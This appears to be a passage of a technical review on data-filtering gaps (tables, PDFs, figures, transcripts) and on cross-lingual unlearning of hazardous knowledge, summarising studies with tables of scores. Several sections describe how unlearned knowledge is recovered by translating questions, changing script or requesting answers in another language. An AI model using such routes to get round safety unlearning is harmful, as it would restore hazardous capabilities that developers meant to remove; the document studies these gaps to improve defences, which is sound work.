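Suppose a journal publishes a study of Orlen blue as a web page and a PDF. The firing temperatures are in a table, and a photograph shows what the glaze looks like when the kiln is too cool. What a model can learn from this paper depends on the software that converts it to plain text.

For the web page, that software is an extractor, which is meant to keep the main content and discard menus and advertisements. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) compares three extractors used to build large open corpora. jusText keeps blocks of ordinary sentences and generally removes tables. trafilatura is designed to rewrite tables with dividers between the cells but can lose the contents. Resiliparse puts spaces between the cells and sometimes merges neighbouring columns. It might turn the glaze table into a line such as "Orlen bl.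 matt 6 1140 12", with no indication of which number is the temperature.

DCLM, the English web collection that O'Brien and colleagues filtered for hazardous biology, used Resiliparse to extract text from web pages. Apertus's web data comes from FineWeb and related collections, and FineWeb used trafilatura. Because the two extractors can differ in what they keep, a hazardous table could be in one corpus and missing from another even if both started from the same web page.

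Li, Gardner and colleagues tested how much the choice of extractor matters by training 7-billion-parameter models on a mixture in which web pages with data tables made up a fifth of the data. They changed only the extractor used on those pages. On questions about Wikipedia tables, the models scored 11.9% with resiliparse, 3.7% with trafilatura and 1.6% with jusText. A model trained on twice as much data but without the added table pages scored 1.1%. The test supplies each table in the prompt, so it measures how well a model reads tables rather than whether it remembers facts from the tables it trained on. Still, the gap suggests that far more usable table content reached the model through resiliparse.

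The extractor affects which pages enter the corpus. In one comparison of three extractors, only 39% of the pages that passed the same quality filters with at least one extractor passed with more than one.

### PDFs return to the corpus

PDFs are harder to process because they store a page as instructions for where to draw each letter and line, and the file doesn't have to mark a block of numbers as a table. For years, most open corpora left PDFs out.

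When developers did look for PDFs in Common Crawl, the public web archive behind most open corpora, they often found only fragments. Until March 2025, the archive kept only the first mebibyte (about a million bytes) of each file. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (Foppiano, 2026) measured the effect on 7.9 million PDFs for which complete originals were also available. The limit had truncated 23% of the documents, which contained 63% of the text. Two common text extractors recovered only 1.4% and 11.4% of the text in the truncated files. Under the current five-mebibyte limit, truncated files would still hold 30% of the text.

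The longest 3% of the documents contained half of all the text. A hazard filter's recall is usually measured as a share of documents, so a filter that caught every PDF in this collection except those would have 97% recall and still leave half the text. A long document such as a thesis or a laboratory manual could teach a complete method.

Hugging Face has since recovered some of the missing files. For *FinePDFs* (2025), it downloaded truncated PDFs again from their original addresses and obtained 137 million usable files from 303 million candidates. The collection, released in September 2025, contains 475 million documents in 1,733 languages and about 3 trillion tokens, according to InfoQ's *Hugging Face Releases FinePDFs* (2025). More than half of the text may be in languages other than English. Foppiano cites a registry that lists 1.19 trillion tokens in the English part and 1.35 trillion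 in 18 other language subsets. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports adding the collection's Italian documents to a model's training data.

Hugging Face sent about 369 million of its 1.29 billion candidate files, mainly scanned documents, to optical character recognition (OCR), in which a model transcribes the text from an image of the page. For the rest, it used cheaper software that reads the text stored in the file. This software often broke tables by misaligning columns or dropping headers. The team trained small models on several versions of the data, and the version with every table removed scored best. They suspected that this was partly because only two of their tests required understanding tables, so they repaired the worst tables and kept the others.

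Newer pipelines use OCR more widely. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a pipeline in which an OCR model converts each PDF page into structured text, and later steps preserve its tables, equations, code and footnotes. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that academic PDFs processed with OCR supplied 805 billion tokens, or 13.6% of the model's pretraining mixture. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes processing tens of millions of PDFs in medicine, law, engineering and other fields, with the stated aim of recovering formulas and tables precisely. The pipeline then split the text into pieces of about 4,096 tokens, so a table can end up in a different piece from the paragraph that explains it. *PubMed-OCR* (2026) provides OCR data for open-access biomedical papers in PubMed Central, the full-text companion to the PubMed database.

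The PDFs clearly bring back a great deal of technical text in many languages, but none of these dataset builders reports how many of the documents are hazardous, or how often the hazardous detail is in a table.

### Captions, figures and laboratory photographs

Text extraction normally keeps a figure's caption and the surrounding paragraphs but drops the figure itself. A text-only model trained on a paper on ceramic glazes might learn that "Figure 2 shows crazing at three temperatures" without learning what the crazing looks like.

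Text extraction preserves only part of a chart, usually in a form that isn't useful. Hugging Face found that the text extracted from charts was mostly axis labels and stray numbers. It discarded extracts with too few letters, and the best setting in its tests required at least 80% of the characters to be letters. This filter removes a lot of clutter, but also the values printed on a bar chart.

Developers of vision-language models, which take images as well as text, can keep figures and train on them together with their captions. Open-access biomedical papers are a natural source because they contain millions of figures that experts have already described. A caption links what the figure shows to its technical name. A text-only forget set can include the caption but not the image.

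The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) includes images as well as text, which suggests that laboratory knowledge is partly visual. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes it as a test of practical troubleshooting for virology experiments, developed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Images suit this purpose, since a researcher whose experiment has failed often starts by looking at it. WMDP contains only text questions, so a developer who tests a filtered or unlearned model only on WMDP does not find out how it would respond to a photograph.

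A model could answer a question that needs an image without having learned the answer from images. It could learn from prose that a certain pattern indicates contamination, then recognise the pattern in a photograph using general visual skills. If so, removing the prose might be enough. The test also doesn't measure how many hazardous images a training corpus contains, and none of the corpus studies above counts them.

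### A recorded lecture

Speech recognition software turns a recording into text by predicting the words that best fit the sound. It handles common words well but tends to replace rare names with familiar words that sound similar, which is how "Orlen" became "or Lynn" in the transcript of the pottery lecture. Automatic transcripts may also lack punctuation and paragraph breaks. If the speaker points at a slide and says "you want to stay below this line", the transcript contains the advice without the number.

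A university may post these transcripts on a web page, where a crawler collects them like any other text. A developer can also run speech recognition on recordings or collect existing caption files. At 150 words a minute, the two million hours of audio and video in OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra would come to 18 billion words, or roughly 24 billion tokens, if they were all continuous speech. That is about 0.2% of the ten trillion tokens of text in the same summary, although OpenAI gives both amounts as minimums. Speech is probably a small part of the corpus by volume, but it may matter out of proportion to its size if people explain practical tricks in talks and never write them down.

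Slides can appear in a corpus separately from the talk they were made for. In the PDF collection that Foppiano studied, files made with PowerPoint were 2.2% of the documents but 0.8% of the text. A slide with three short labels and a number has the same problem as a table, because the speaker gave the explanation aloud.

Some pipelines remove transcripts while cleaning out noise. According to *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection deleted subtitle files and tables full of digits from its source code collection because it considered them noise. This cleaning applied only to code repositories, so it would not have affected transcripts on web pages.

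Neither OpenAI's summary nor any of the corpus studies above gives even a rough count of hazardous lectures, podcasts or instructional videos. A keyword search like the one on the Apertus data would undercount them because transcription software garbles the words a searcher would look for.

### Why filters fitted to articles misclassify other formats

Developers have run into this problem with filters for language and quality. Hugging Face found that its language identifier struggled on pages with tables or many non-alphabetic characters, so the team temporarily removed the tables before identifying the language of the rest. Reflection built a detector for OCR errors in which the model keeps repeating the same text. As *Beam Model Technical Report* explains, real tables also contain repeated text, so the detector had to account for whether the text came from a table or a paragraph.

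A hazard filter has the same problem. A keyword blocklist can miss a table that names its subject only in the title, because extraction may have separated the title from the numbers. It can also miss a transcript that mentions the subject repeatedly but always misspells it. The artificial lectures in the Deep Ignorance training data do not test whether a filter catches misspelled terms, because they kept the technical terms intact.

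If a table reaches the classifier, the result is as hard to predict as for foreign-language text. The classifier learned mainly from sentences, and a column of numbers contains few of the cues it relies on, so it might discard many harmless tables and still miss a hazardous one. Nobody has published its recall on tables or real transcripts.

Ordinary quality filters may have hidden part of the problem. They keep text that resembles good writing, so they tend to discard bare tables. Hazard filters remove text that resembles hazardous papers, so they tend to let the same tables through. When developers used both, the quality filter could catch some of what the hazard filter missed. But developers want technical material and are now changing their quality filters to keep it. *Beam Model Technical Report* estimates that widely used web filters would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in its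 mathematics, code and science web data, about 1.8 trillion in all. Reflection replaced those filters with separate ones for each subject. Most of the text this saved is surely harmless and useful, but a developer who makes the same change and keeps a hazard filter fitted to articles will rely on that filter for much more text it was not built to recognise.

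## Facts learned in one language, unlearned in another

Suppose the Russian web page is the only document in the corpus that gives the firing temperature of Orlen blue. The developer has never seen the page, but writes English questions and answers about the temperature and uses them as a forget set. To test whether such a forget set removes what a model learned from the Russian page, researchers teach a model invented facts in one language and then train it to unlearn them in another.

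### Unlearning in English what a model learned in another language

Xiang and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the case where a forget set misses a source in another language. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate TOFU's questions and answers about invented authors into German, Turkish, Russian and Chinese, then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B on each language. Next they trained each copy to forget two of the 200 authors, using forget examples in a single language, and questioned it in every language. For unlearning they used DPO, with versions of "I don't know" as the preferred answers. They repeated the unlearning with five random choices of authors.

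They scored the answers with a natural language inference model, a classifier that judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. For a model's answer $x$ and the correct answer $y$, the score is

$$S = \frac{P_E(x,y)+P_E(y,x)}{2}\,\big(1-P_C(x,y)\big)\big(1-P_N(x,y)\big)$$

where $P_E$, $P_C$ and $P_N$ are the probabilities of implication, contradiction and neither. An answer scores well only if it and the correct answer imply each other. "I don't know" does neither, so the last factor brings its score close to zero. Human judges agreed with the classifier on 85% of a sample of Russian answers and 93% of Chinese ones, with the other languages in between.

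The table gives scores out of 100 for questions in the language the copy had learned the facts in. It also includes Gemma2-9B, on which Xiang and colleagues ran the experiment once.

| Language of the facts | Qwen: before unlearning | Qwen: after unlearning in English | Qwen: after unlearning in the same language | Gemma: before unlearning | Gemma: after unlearning in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
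| German | 90 | 49 | 4 | 95 | 16 |
| Turkish | 99 | 44 | 4 | 91 | 8 |
| Russian | 95 | 85 | 5 | 90 | 30 |
| Chinese | 82 | 82 | 5 | 91 | 49 |

On Qwen, unlearning with English examples lowered scores by 41 points in German and 55 in Turkish, roughly half of each score, but by 10 points in Russian and not at all in Chinese. (The 95% intervals are ±8 points for German and Turkish, ±3 for Russian and ±7 for Chinese.) Examples in the language being tested removed nearly all of the score, so the facts were not unusually hard to unlearn. General damage doesn't explain the German and Turkish losses, because scores on the authors the model was meant to remember fell by only one or two points.

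If the developer had tested only in English, unlearning would have appeared to work. The copy that learned the facts in Russian scored 12 on English questions before unlearning and 2 afterwards, but it still scored 85 in Russian.

The copy that learned in Turkish scored only 11 on English questions before unlearning, yet unlearning in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. Training a model not to answer in English can evidently suppress facts that it could hardly state in English before. Xiang and colleagues suggest that questions in both languages lead to the same internal representation, and that the model's main difficulty is putting that representation into English words.

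English examples worked much better on Gemma than on Qwen, leaving a Russian score of 30 compared with 85, although the two models are similar in size and Xiang and colleagues used the same translated facts and method for both. A developer with a third model couldn't use either figure as an estimate. Even on Gemma, the copy that learned in Chinese kept more than half its score.

### Script, language family and share of the training data

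Xiang and colleagues chose the languages to separate the possible influences of alphabet and language family. German shares both with English, Turkish shares only the alphabet, Russian shares only the family (Indo-European), and Chinese shares neither. On both models, scores fell by the largest share in Turkish, followed by German, Russian and Chinese.

A language's alphabet seems to matter more than its family, since Turkish is unrelated to English and the model still forgot more in Turkish than in German. Names could be part of the reason, because an invented author's name looks much the same in English, German and Turkish, while Russian and Chinese writers usually spell it in their own script. If unlearning depends partly on how the name is spelled, it would carry over more easily to German and Turkish. This explanation is speculative, but if it is right, unlearning in English might work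 better on hazardous research papers in Russian and Chinese than it did on the invented authors, because the papers contain Latin species names and chemical formulae.

The evidence for an effect of language family is weak. It rests mainly on the difference between a 10-point drop in Russian and no drop in Chinese, and the two intervals touch at 7 points.

Xiang and colleagues also argue that unlearning spreads further from languages that supplied more of the pretraining data, which they take to be English and Chinese. Their results support this for English but not for Chinese. English examples lowered the German score by 41 points, while German examples lowered the English score of a copy that had learned in English by 17. For English and Turkish, the drops were 55 and 16. Chinese examples removed 6 points from the copy that learned in Russian and 17 from the one that learned in Turkish,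 less than the 11 and 29 points that German examples removed. Qwen's developers are Chinese and the model knows the language well, so something other than the amount of training data must limit how far Chinese unlearning spreads.

The choice of method can also remove the effect of the alphabet. Xiang and colleagues replaced DPO with NPO and with gradient ascent in single runs whose starting scores are identical to Gemma's. After unlearning on English examples with NPO, scores were 41 in German, 31 in Turkish, 34 in Russian and 37 in Chinese. With gradient ascent, all four were between 10 and 18. Xiang and colleagues call these results broadly consistent with the DPO ones. The results do show that forgetting spreads between languages, but the four languages no longer rank as they did with DPO.

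Gradient ascent may be less precise than DPO. Gradient ascent on Russian examples lowered the Turkish score of Gemma's Turkish copy by 64 points, while DPO on the same examples lowered it by 4. Some of that extra drop could be damage to the model's knowledge of authors in general. The only published scores for the authors a model was meant to remember are for DPO on Qwen, so they can't confirm or rule this out.

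Farashah, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Amnesia*, compared more pairs of languages. They trained Aya-Expanse 8B, a multilingual model, on TOFU in ten languages at once, then unlearned two authors in one language at a time. This experiment can show which pairs of languages influence each other, but not what happens to a fact with a single foreign source, because the model had learned every fact in all ten languages.

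For each pair, they divided the probability of the correct answer after unlearning by its probability before, so a lower ratio means more forgetting. Unlearning in English left a ratio of 0.38 in Russian, while unlearning in Russian left a ratio of 0.20 in English. Russian had the stronger effect despite having less training data, the reverse of what follows from Xiang and colleagues' argument. Unlearning in Farsi left a ratio of 0.31 in Arabic, but unlearning in Arabic had little effect on Farsi.

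The best predictor Farashah and colleagues found of how much remained after unlearning was the distance between two languages' syntax, meaning how differently they build sentences. The correlation was 0.35 to 0.40, depending on the method, and measures based on the languages' sounds did worse. A correlation of that size accounts for only about 12% to 16% of the variation between language pairs, so a developer couldn't use it to decide which languages are safe to leave out.

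*Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) tested six unlearning methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Forgetting was incomplete when the task was to remove knowledge from every language, and it spread to other languages when the task was to remove knowledge from only one. Current methods evidently don't control this spread well, so a good result in one foreign language is weak evidence about another.

### Questions in one language, answers in another

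A user can ask a question in one language and request the answer in another. Xiang and colleagues tested this before unlearning. When they questioned the copy that had learned in Russian in English but told it to answer in Russian, its score rose by 20 points. Requesting answers in the language each copy had learned in added 33 points for the German and Turkish copies, but only 11 for the Chinese one. So the low English scores understated how much an English speaker could get out of these models.

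In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) call each combination of question language and answer language a route. They translated TOFU and parts of a second benchmark into 174 combinations of language and script, 101 of which have few digital resources. They then fine-tuned three small models, Tiny Aya, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, in each of 27 languages, producing 81 models that had each learned the facts in one language. They also trained a retain-only oracle for each of the 81.

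On each route they measured the probability that a model gives to the correct answer when researchers feed it that answer one token at a time, adjusted for the answer's length. Let $p_{FT}$ be this probability for the fine-tuned model, $p_U$ for the unlearned model and $p_O$ for the oracle. Residual access is then

$$R = \frac{p_U - p_O}{p_{FT} - p_O}$$

Suppose a model gives "1,140 °C" a probability of 0.80 before unlearning and 0.45 afterwards. An oracle trained on text about similar glazes, but none about Orlen blue, gives it 0.10. Then $R = (0.45-0.10)/(0.80-0.10) = 0.5$, so half the knowledge that came from the forget set is still accessible. Without the oracle, the developer might mistake the 0.10 that comes from good guessing for a failure of unlearning. An $R$ below zero means that the unlearned model gives the correct answer less probability than the oracle does.

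Comparing methods also requires a common stopping point. In one of Farashah and colleagues' examples, after unlearning in French, the model answered a French question about an author's prize by repeating part of his name over and over. It had stopped writing French as well as giving the correct answer. Such gibberish can be mistaken for forgetting in any language it spreads to. Conversely, a method that has hardly changed the model can be wrongly credited with preserving other knowledge.

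Skow and colleagues therefore saved each model at frequent intervals during unlearning and used the first version that had closed at least 95% of the gap to its oracle in the language used for unlearning. For models unlearned in several languages, the average had to reach 95% and each language at least 90%. Because they compared methods only at this point, their results show how far forgetting has spread when the developer's own test first looks satisfactory. They don't show what a few hundred more training steps would do to other languages or to the model's other abilities.

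#### How far the facts spread

Before any unlearning, fine-tuning in one language raised the probability of the correct answer by 0.82 on average when both question and answer were in that language. The gain was 0.47 when only the question was in another language and 0.09 when both were. The models could process questions about the new facts in many languages but had trouble producing the answers in those languages.

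English questions worked best. They gained about 0.65 on each of the three models, averaged over the languages in which the models had learned the facts, as long as the answer stayed in the original language. An English speaker who didn't know about the Russian glaze page could ask in English, request an answer in Russian, and paste it into a translator. The risk from missing a foreign-language source therefore extends well beyond people who speak that language.

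According to Farashah and colleagues, TaiMing Lu and Philipp Koehn had already shown in *Learn and Unlearn* (2025) that misinformation introduced in one language can spread to others, and that standard unlearning centred on English does not do enough to stop it. Lu and Koehn attributed the spread mainly to how much data each language has. Farashah and colleagues cite the lopsided pairs above to argue that the amount of data does not fully explain it.

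#### How far the forgetting spread

In the next test, Skow and colleagues unlearned the facts in the same language the models had learned them in. This is easier than the task in Xiang and colleagues' experiment, because the developer has found the right source and only has to check whether other languages still give access to it. The table shows the percentage of the gap to the oracle that each method removed, averaged over models, and how the other languages compared. SimNPO is the variant of NPO that doesn't use a reference model.

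| | SimNPO | Gradient difference | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed: question and answer in the original language | 97.2% | 99.7% | 100.2% |
| Removed: question in another language, answer in the original | 91.0% | 96.4% | 91.1% |
| Removed: question and answer both in another language | 81.8% | 110.5% | 63.5% |
| Other languages in which the method removed at least 90% | 30.0% | 71.1% | 18.0% |
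| Access left in the worst language | 49.2% | 26.2% | 75.4% |

All three methods did fairly well at closing the route that is useful to an outsider, in which the question is in another language and the answer is in the original one. Removal was weaker when both were in another language. With RMU, only 18% of the other languages reached 90% removal, and about 75% of access remained in the worst one. In Skow and colleagues' table, only RMU fits their statement that fewer than 20% of alternative routes closed as fully as the original one. RMU's makers designed it to generalise from a sample, but its effect spread least between languages in this test.

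Gradient difference looks much better, but its average of 110.5% means it often pushed models below their oracles. A model that assigns a true answer a lower probability than a model that never learned it may have lost more than the fact, such as some of its ability to write in that language. An average above 100% can also hide languages in which much access remains. In the worst language, 26% remained.

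These percentages need care because residual access is a share of what the model could do before unlearning. Skow and colleagues included a route in the list of worst languages if the fine-tuned model gave the correct answer a probability of at least 0.10 and at least 0.05 more than the oracle did. If the probability on a route was 0.20 before unlearning, 0.175 after it and 0.10 for the oracle, then $R$ is 0.75, as high as the worst case for RMU, but the model would rarely have produced the answer even before unlearning. The figure of 75% shows that forgetting did not spread, but a user might still have been unlikely to obtain the fact.

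Unlearning sometimes worked worst in widely spoken languages. With RMU, the targeted knowledge remained most accessible in Russian in 27 of 70 models and in English in 10. With SimNPO, the results were more scattered, and the languages that most often ranked first were Kannada, North Levantine Arabic and Kamba. Choi, Min and Choo had found earlier, in *Cross-Lingual Unlearning of Selective Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (2024), that unlearning in one language need not transfer to others. In Farashah and colleagues' summary, this leaves sensitive information exposed in low-resource languages. Skow and colleagues' rankings suggest that developers should worry about large languages as well. Those are probably the greater concern for hazardous knowledge, since far more technical documents exist in Russian than in Kamba.

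### The same language in a different script

Formal Hindi appears in Devanagari, but people also write the language in Latin letters. Skow and colleagues used this to change the script of a question without changing its language or wording. They kept all the answers in Devanagari.

In one example, unlearning used questions written in Latin letters. The probability of the correct answer to one such question fell from 0.538 to less than 0.001. When the same question was written in Devanagari, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955, so the model had learned to suppress the answer for the Latin spelling but still gave it almost as readily as before for the Devanagari one.

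The example was typical. Over 16 runs with two models and two methods, unlearning suppressed the answer far more when the test questions used the same script as the forget examples. The average difference was 6.05 for SimNPO and 8.26 for RMU on a logarithmic scale, where 6 is a factor of about 400 in probability. The Latin spelling in the published example follows the scholarly practice of marking long vowels with accents, which most people leave out when they type. Informal Hindi in Latin script on the web would therefore differ from a Devanagari forget set at least as much.

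This result makes it harder to say what the experiments with different languages measure. Part of the gap between English and Russian may come from a change in the form of the question and have little to do with Russian itself. Rewording the question in English also had some effect. After unlearning, the correct answer had a probability of 0.827 when the question began "Tell me the full name of the author" and 0.621 when it was reordered to begin "What is the full name". On all three models, the unlearned facts were most accessible through questions rephrased with a different modal verb, such as "can" or "might".

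The cause affects what would fix the problem. If the model is reacting to surface form, adding varied examples in a few scripts might help more than adding many languages that share one script. The cause may otherwise matter little to someone building a forget set, because a Russian document changes the language, the script and usually the wording together.

### Translated tests of knowledge from pretraining

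The models learned all the facts discussed so far through fine-tuning, but models learn real hazardous knowledge during pretraining, from many documents. A few researchers have tested unlearning of such knowledge in translation.

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) unlearned the WMDP subjects in Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two methods, RMU and LLMU. LLMU is a form of gradient ascent with a term that preserves other behaviour. They then tried many ways of getting round the unlearning, including translating the questions into other languages, replacing technical terms, and putting a few solved questions on unrelated subjects in front. They report only the most successful way for each model, which was a translation in four of the eight WMDP tests.

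The overall scores are hard to interpret because the unlearned models often failed to choose any answer, which counted as wrong. Doshi and Stickland also report accuracy on only the questions a model answered. Dividing the overall score by this accuracy gives the share of questions the model answered.

| Unlearned model and WMDP subject | Language of the questions | Share answered | Accuracy when answering | Overall accuracy |
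|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr with RMU, biology | English | 37% | 39.1% | 14.6% |
| | Hindi | 91% | 32.1% | 29.3% |
| Zephyr with LLMU, biology | English | 27% | 68.9% | 18.5% |
| | Bengali | 76% | 33.3% | 25.4% |
| Llama with LLMU, biology | English | 5% | 59.4% | 3.0% |
| | Hindi | 77% | 48.6% | 37.4% |
| Llama with LLMU, cybersecurity | English | 2% | 51.4% | 1.0% |
| | Farsi | 38% | 46.8% | 17.8% |

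In every case, translation made the model answer many more questions, but that alone doesn't show that it knew the answers. Zephyr got about a third right in Hindi and Bengali, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and picking the best of many tricks slightly inflates such results. The convincing evidence comes from Llama with LLMU, which answered only one question in twenty in English but got nearly half of the questions it answered in Hindi right. This shows that some hazardous knowledge that English questions could hardly elicit was available in Hindi.

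Llama with RMU held up better in biology. Its highest score was only 21.3%, which came from solved questions in elementary mathematics, and no translation scored higher. RMU therefore suppressed biology across languages fairly well here, in contrast to its results on invented authors. That might be because the forget set covered a whole field, and anything that looks like virology triggers the same disruption in any language.

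Doshi and Stickland don't report how the original models scored on the translated questions, so readers can't calculate residual access. A model that scores 71% in English might score only 45% in Hindi before unlearning, and a score of 37% afterward would then mean that most of its Hindi knowledge had survived. If it would have scored 65% before, the same 37% would mean that much of the unlearning had carried over. The knowledge was still in the weights, since fine-tuning on ordinary web text brought all four unlearned models back to about their original biology scores.

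Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu (2026), in *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models*, used school chemistry as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and did report the missing baselines. They applied RMU to Llama-3.1-8B with questions in English, Spanish and Portuguese, then tested the model in German, French, Hindi and Italian, which were held out. When they changed an early layer, accuracy in Italian fell from 80% to 2% on chemistry and from 62% to zero on history and law, which the model was meant to keep. Guessing on four-choice questions would give 25%, so the model had lost the ability to answer Italian questions at all, and the drop in chemistry is not evidence that the unlearning transferred.

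Changing a layer near the end neither helped nor harmed the model, since English chemistry stayed at 86%. Li, Chandrasekaran and Yu report much better results from a middle layer. The early-layer result is the more important warning for a developer testing a forget set, because a low score on hazardous questions in a held-out language is evidence of forgetting only if the model still answers harmless questions in that language.

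Stereotypes gave the most encouraging result. Farashah and colleagues turned stereotypes about nationalities into multiple-choice questions and trained Aya-Expanse 8B to choose "Unknown" instead of the stereotyped nationality. Training in English alone clearly reduced stereotyped answers in all ten languages. The model had learned these stereotypes in pretraining, so unlearning may spread better when a model has absorbed something from many sources. But the test allows a simpler explanation. Every question had the same form and offered "Unknown", so the model may have learned a habit of picking that option, which would transfer easily between languages. That habit may not help with hazardous questions, which rarely come with a safe option to pick.

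### From invented authors to hazardous documents

Xiang and colleagues caution that their results apply best to small numbers of simple facts that a model learned after pretraining. It isn't clear which way these limits bias the estimate for hazardous knowledge, and they probably don't all bias it in the same direction.

The English forget set was an exact, question-by-question translation of what the model had learned in the other language, which makes English unlearning look better than it would in practice. A developer who has missed a Russian source doesn't know what it says, so their English forget set might cover the same laboratory technique in general terms and leave out the one detail that only the Russian author recorded. If exact translations removed 10 points out of 95 on Qwen, related English material would probably remove less, unless the method damages the whole subject, as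 RMU is meant to.

Pretraining could change the result in either direction. If dozens of pretraining documents contain a fact, the model may represent it in a way that depends less on language, and unlearning it in English would then have more effect in other languages. The same repetition may make the fact harder to remove in any language. Doshi and Stickland's results fit both possibilities, since unlearning suppressed some knowledge in translation and left some available.

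Model size probably matters too, and all the figures above come from models with 9 billion parameters or fewer. Larger models handle foreign languages better, which could help forgetting spread, but would also create more routes to a fact that unlearning would have to remove and could miss. In Skow and colleagues' experiment, Llama was the weakest of the three models in most languages, and the facts became accessible in only about 30% of the other languages, compared with about 65% for Tiny Aya and Qwen.

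A hazardous procedure requires many facts, which helps the developer when unlearning transfers only partly. Suppose that making Orlen blue takes five separate facts, and treat the scores on Qwen as independent chances of getting each one right. Before unlearning, the copy that learned in German would get all five right 59% of the time ($0.90^5$). After English unlearning lowers its score to 49, that chance falls to about 3%. In Russian it falls only from 77% to 44%. Halving the score for single facts comes close to removing the whole procedure, while a loss of 10 points leaves it largely usable. Real errors are not independent, and a user can ask again or look up a missing step, so the true protection would be weaker in both languages.

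## Facts learned in several languages, and errors in measuring what remains

In the glaze example, both the English article and the Russian page give the kiln temperature, so the model has two chances to learn it. The model may also be able to state the temperature in Spanish, which none of the documents used. To imitate this situation, researchers teach a model the same facts in several languages, unlearn some of them, and ask about them in every language. Some report that forgetting spreads to nearly every language, while others report that it is mostly confined to the language of the forget set. Much of the disagreement comes from how they measured forgetting.

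### Scoring one fact across many languages

Suppose a model still answers 20% of the forget questions in English and 20% in Spanish. Those scores don't show whether it remembers the same facts in both. If none of the facts overlap, someone who asks in both languages can recover 40% of the forget set.

In *Knowledge Beyond Language*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) propose two scores that track each fact across languages. They invented 200 people, wrote 19 questions about each, and translated the questions into nine other languages, leaving the names in English. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the facts in eight of the ten languages, then had it unlearn the facts about 1%, 3% or 5% of the people in the same eight. They held Afrikaans and Spanish out of both steps. To mark an answer, they translated it into English and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether it meant the same as the correct one.

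The Knowledge Persistence Score (KPS) measures how often a fact that is gone in one language is still available in another. In their example, an invented woman has a master's degree in data science. After unlearning, the model answers "electrical engineering" in Albanian but still gives "data science" in Afrikaans. For a base language $l_1$ and another language $l_2$, let

$$\text{ps}(l_1,l_2)=\frac{\text{number of target facts wrong in } l_1 \text{ but right in } l_2}{\text{number of target facts wrong in } l_1}$$

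KPS is the average of this share over the other languages. If unlearning removes eight facts about Orlen blue in English, and the model still recalls two of those eight in Spanish and one in Afrikaans, the shares are 0.25 and 0.125 and the KPS is about 0.19. Facts that the model still recalls in English don't count, so a method that removes almost nothing can get a good KPS.

The table shows some of the results for NPO. Lower is better.

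| Base language | 1% forgotten: held-out | 1%: trained | 3%: held-out | 3%: trained | 5%: held-out | 5%: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Russian | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Tamil | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| Average of all eight | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

These facts persisted even though the forget set covered all eight trained languages. A fact that was gone in English was usually gone elsewhere too. In the 3% test, however, an average of 44% of the facts gone in Tamil were still available in each of the other trained languages. A developer who could test in only one language would learn most from English, at least for this model. The model had never seen the facts in Afrikaans or Spanish and could probably state fewer of them to begin with. KPS doesn't adjust for that, so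 the lower figures for these two languages don't mean that held-out languages are safer.

The Knowledge Separability Score (KSS) measures how well unlearning targeted the right facts. Each fact gets a forgetting score, which is 1 minus the share of languages in which the model still answers correctly, though a variant uses the probability of the correct answer instead. KSS-ROC is the chance that a randomly chosen target fact has a higher forgetting score than a randomly chosen fact the model should keep. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. KSS-PR penalizes the forgetting of other facts more heavily. It measures how consistently the facts with the highest forgetting scores are targets, and its chance level is the targets' share of all facts, which is 0.01 in the 1% test.

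The difference matters because targets are rare. The 1% test has 38 target facts and 3,762 to keep, so a method that damages 5% of the facts to keep damages 188, about five times the number of targets. In the trained languages, pruning, which deletes parts of the network, scored 0.91 on KSS-ROC but only 0.12 on KSS-PR, while NPO scored 0.99 and 0.88. No method exceeded 0.76 on KSS-ROC in the held-out languages, so unlearning separated the targets from other facts much less well there.

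### Answers in the wrong language

The same group had earlier found that a model can get a perfect score for forgetting without having forgotten. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, taught Qwen2-7B facts about 40 invented people in English, German, Chinese, Russian and Korean, then unlearned some of the people with English examples only. They scored the answers by exact match and by word overlap with the correct answer. In English, German, Russian and Korean, both scores were zero.

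The model was answering in Chinese, and a Chinese answer shares no words with the English reference answer, so even correct answers scored zero. When ChatGPT graded the answers by meaning instead, the unlearned model got 43% of the forget questions right in English and German, 36% in Russian, and 64% in Korean and Chinese.

These percentages are rough. They are all multiples of one fourteenth, which fits a forget set of two people with seven questions each, so the gap between Russian and German is a single question. Guessing also raises the scores, since gender had two possible values in the data and religion and education had three each. Going by the published lists of values, random guessing would score about 20%. The model clearly still knew something, but less than a reader would infer from the 43% score.

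The zeros should have raised suspicion, because Qwen2 also scored zero in those four languages on people it was meant to remember. When ChatGPT judged the answers, Qwen2's accuracy on those people was 90% or higher in every language. From the zeros alone, a developer might have concluded that unlearning had ruined the model.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that, under gradient ascent, a model with closely linked languages can easily make the English words in the answer less probable by switching to the equivalent words in another language. Llama 3.1 behaved similarly, answering English questions mostly in Spanish, while Llama 2, which was trained mainly on English, hardly switched. Qwen2 didn't switch either when it had learned the facts only in English, and adding forget examples in all five languages nearly eliminated the switching.

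Word overlap can also overstate how much a model retains. After unlearning, Llama 2 gave only 36% of the English forget answers exactly, but its overlap score was 0.87. The answers followed fixed templates, so a sentence with the wrong hobby still matched most of the words.

### One model, two verdicts

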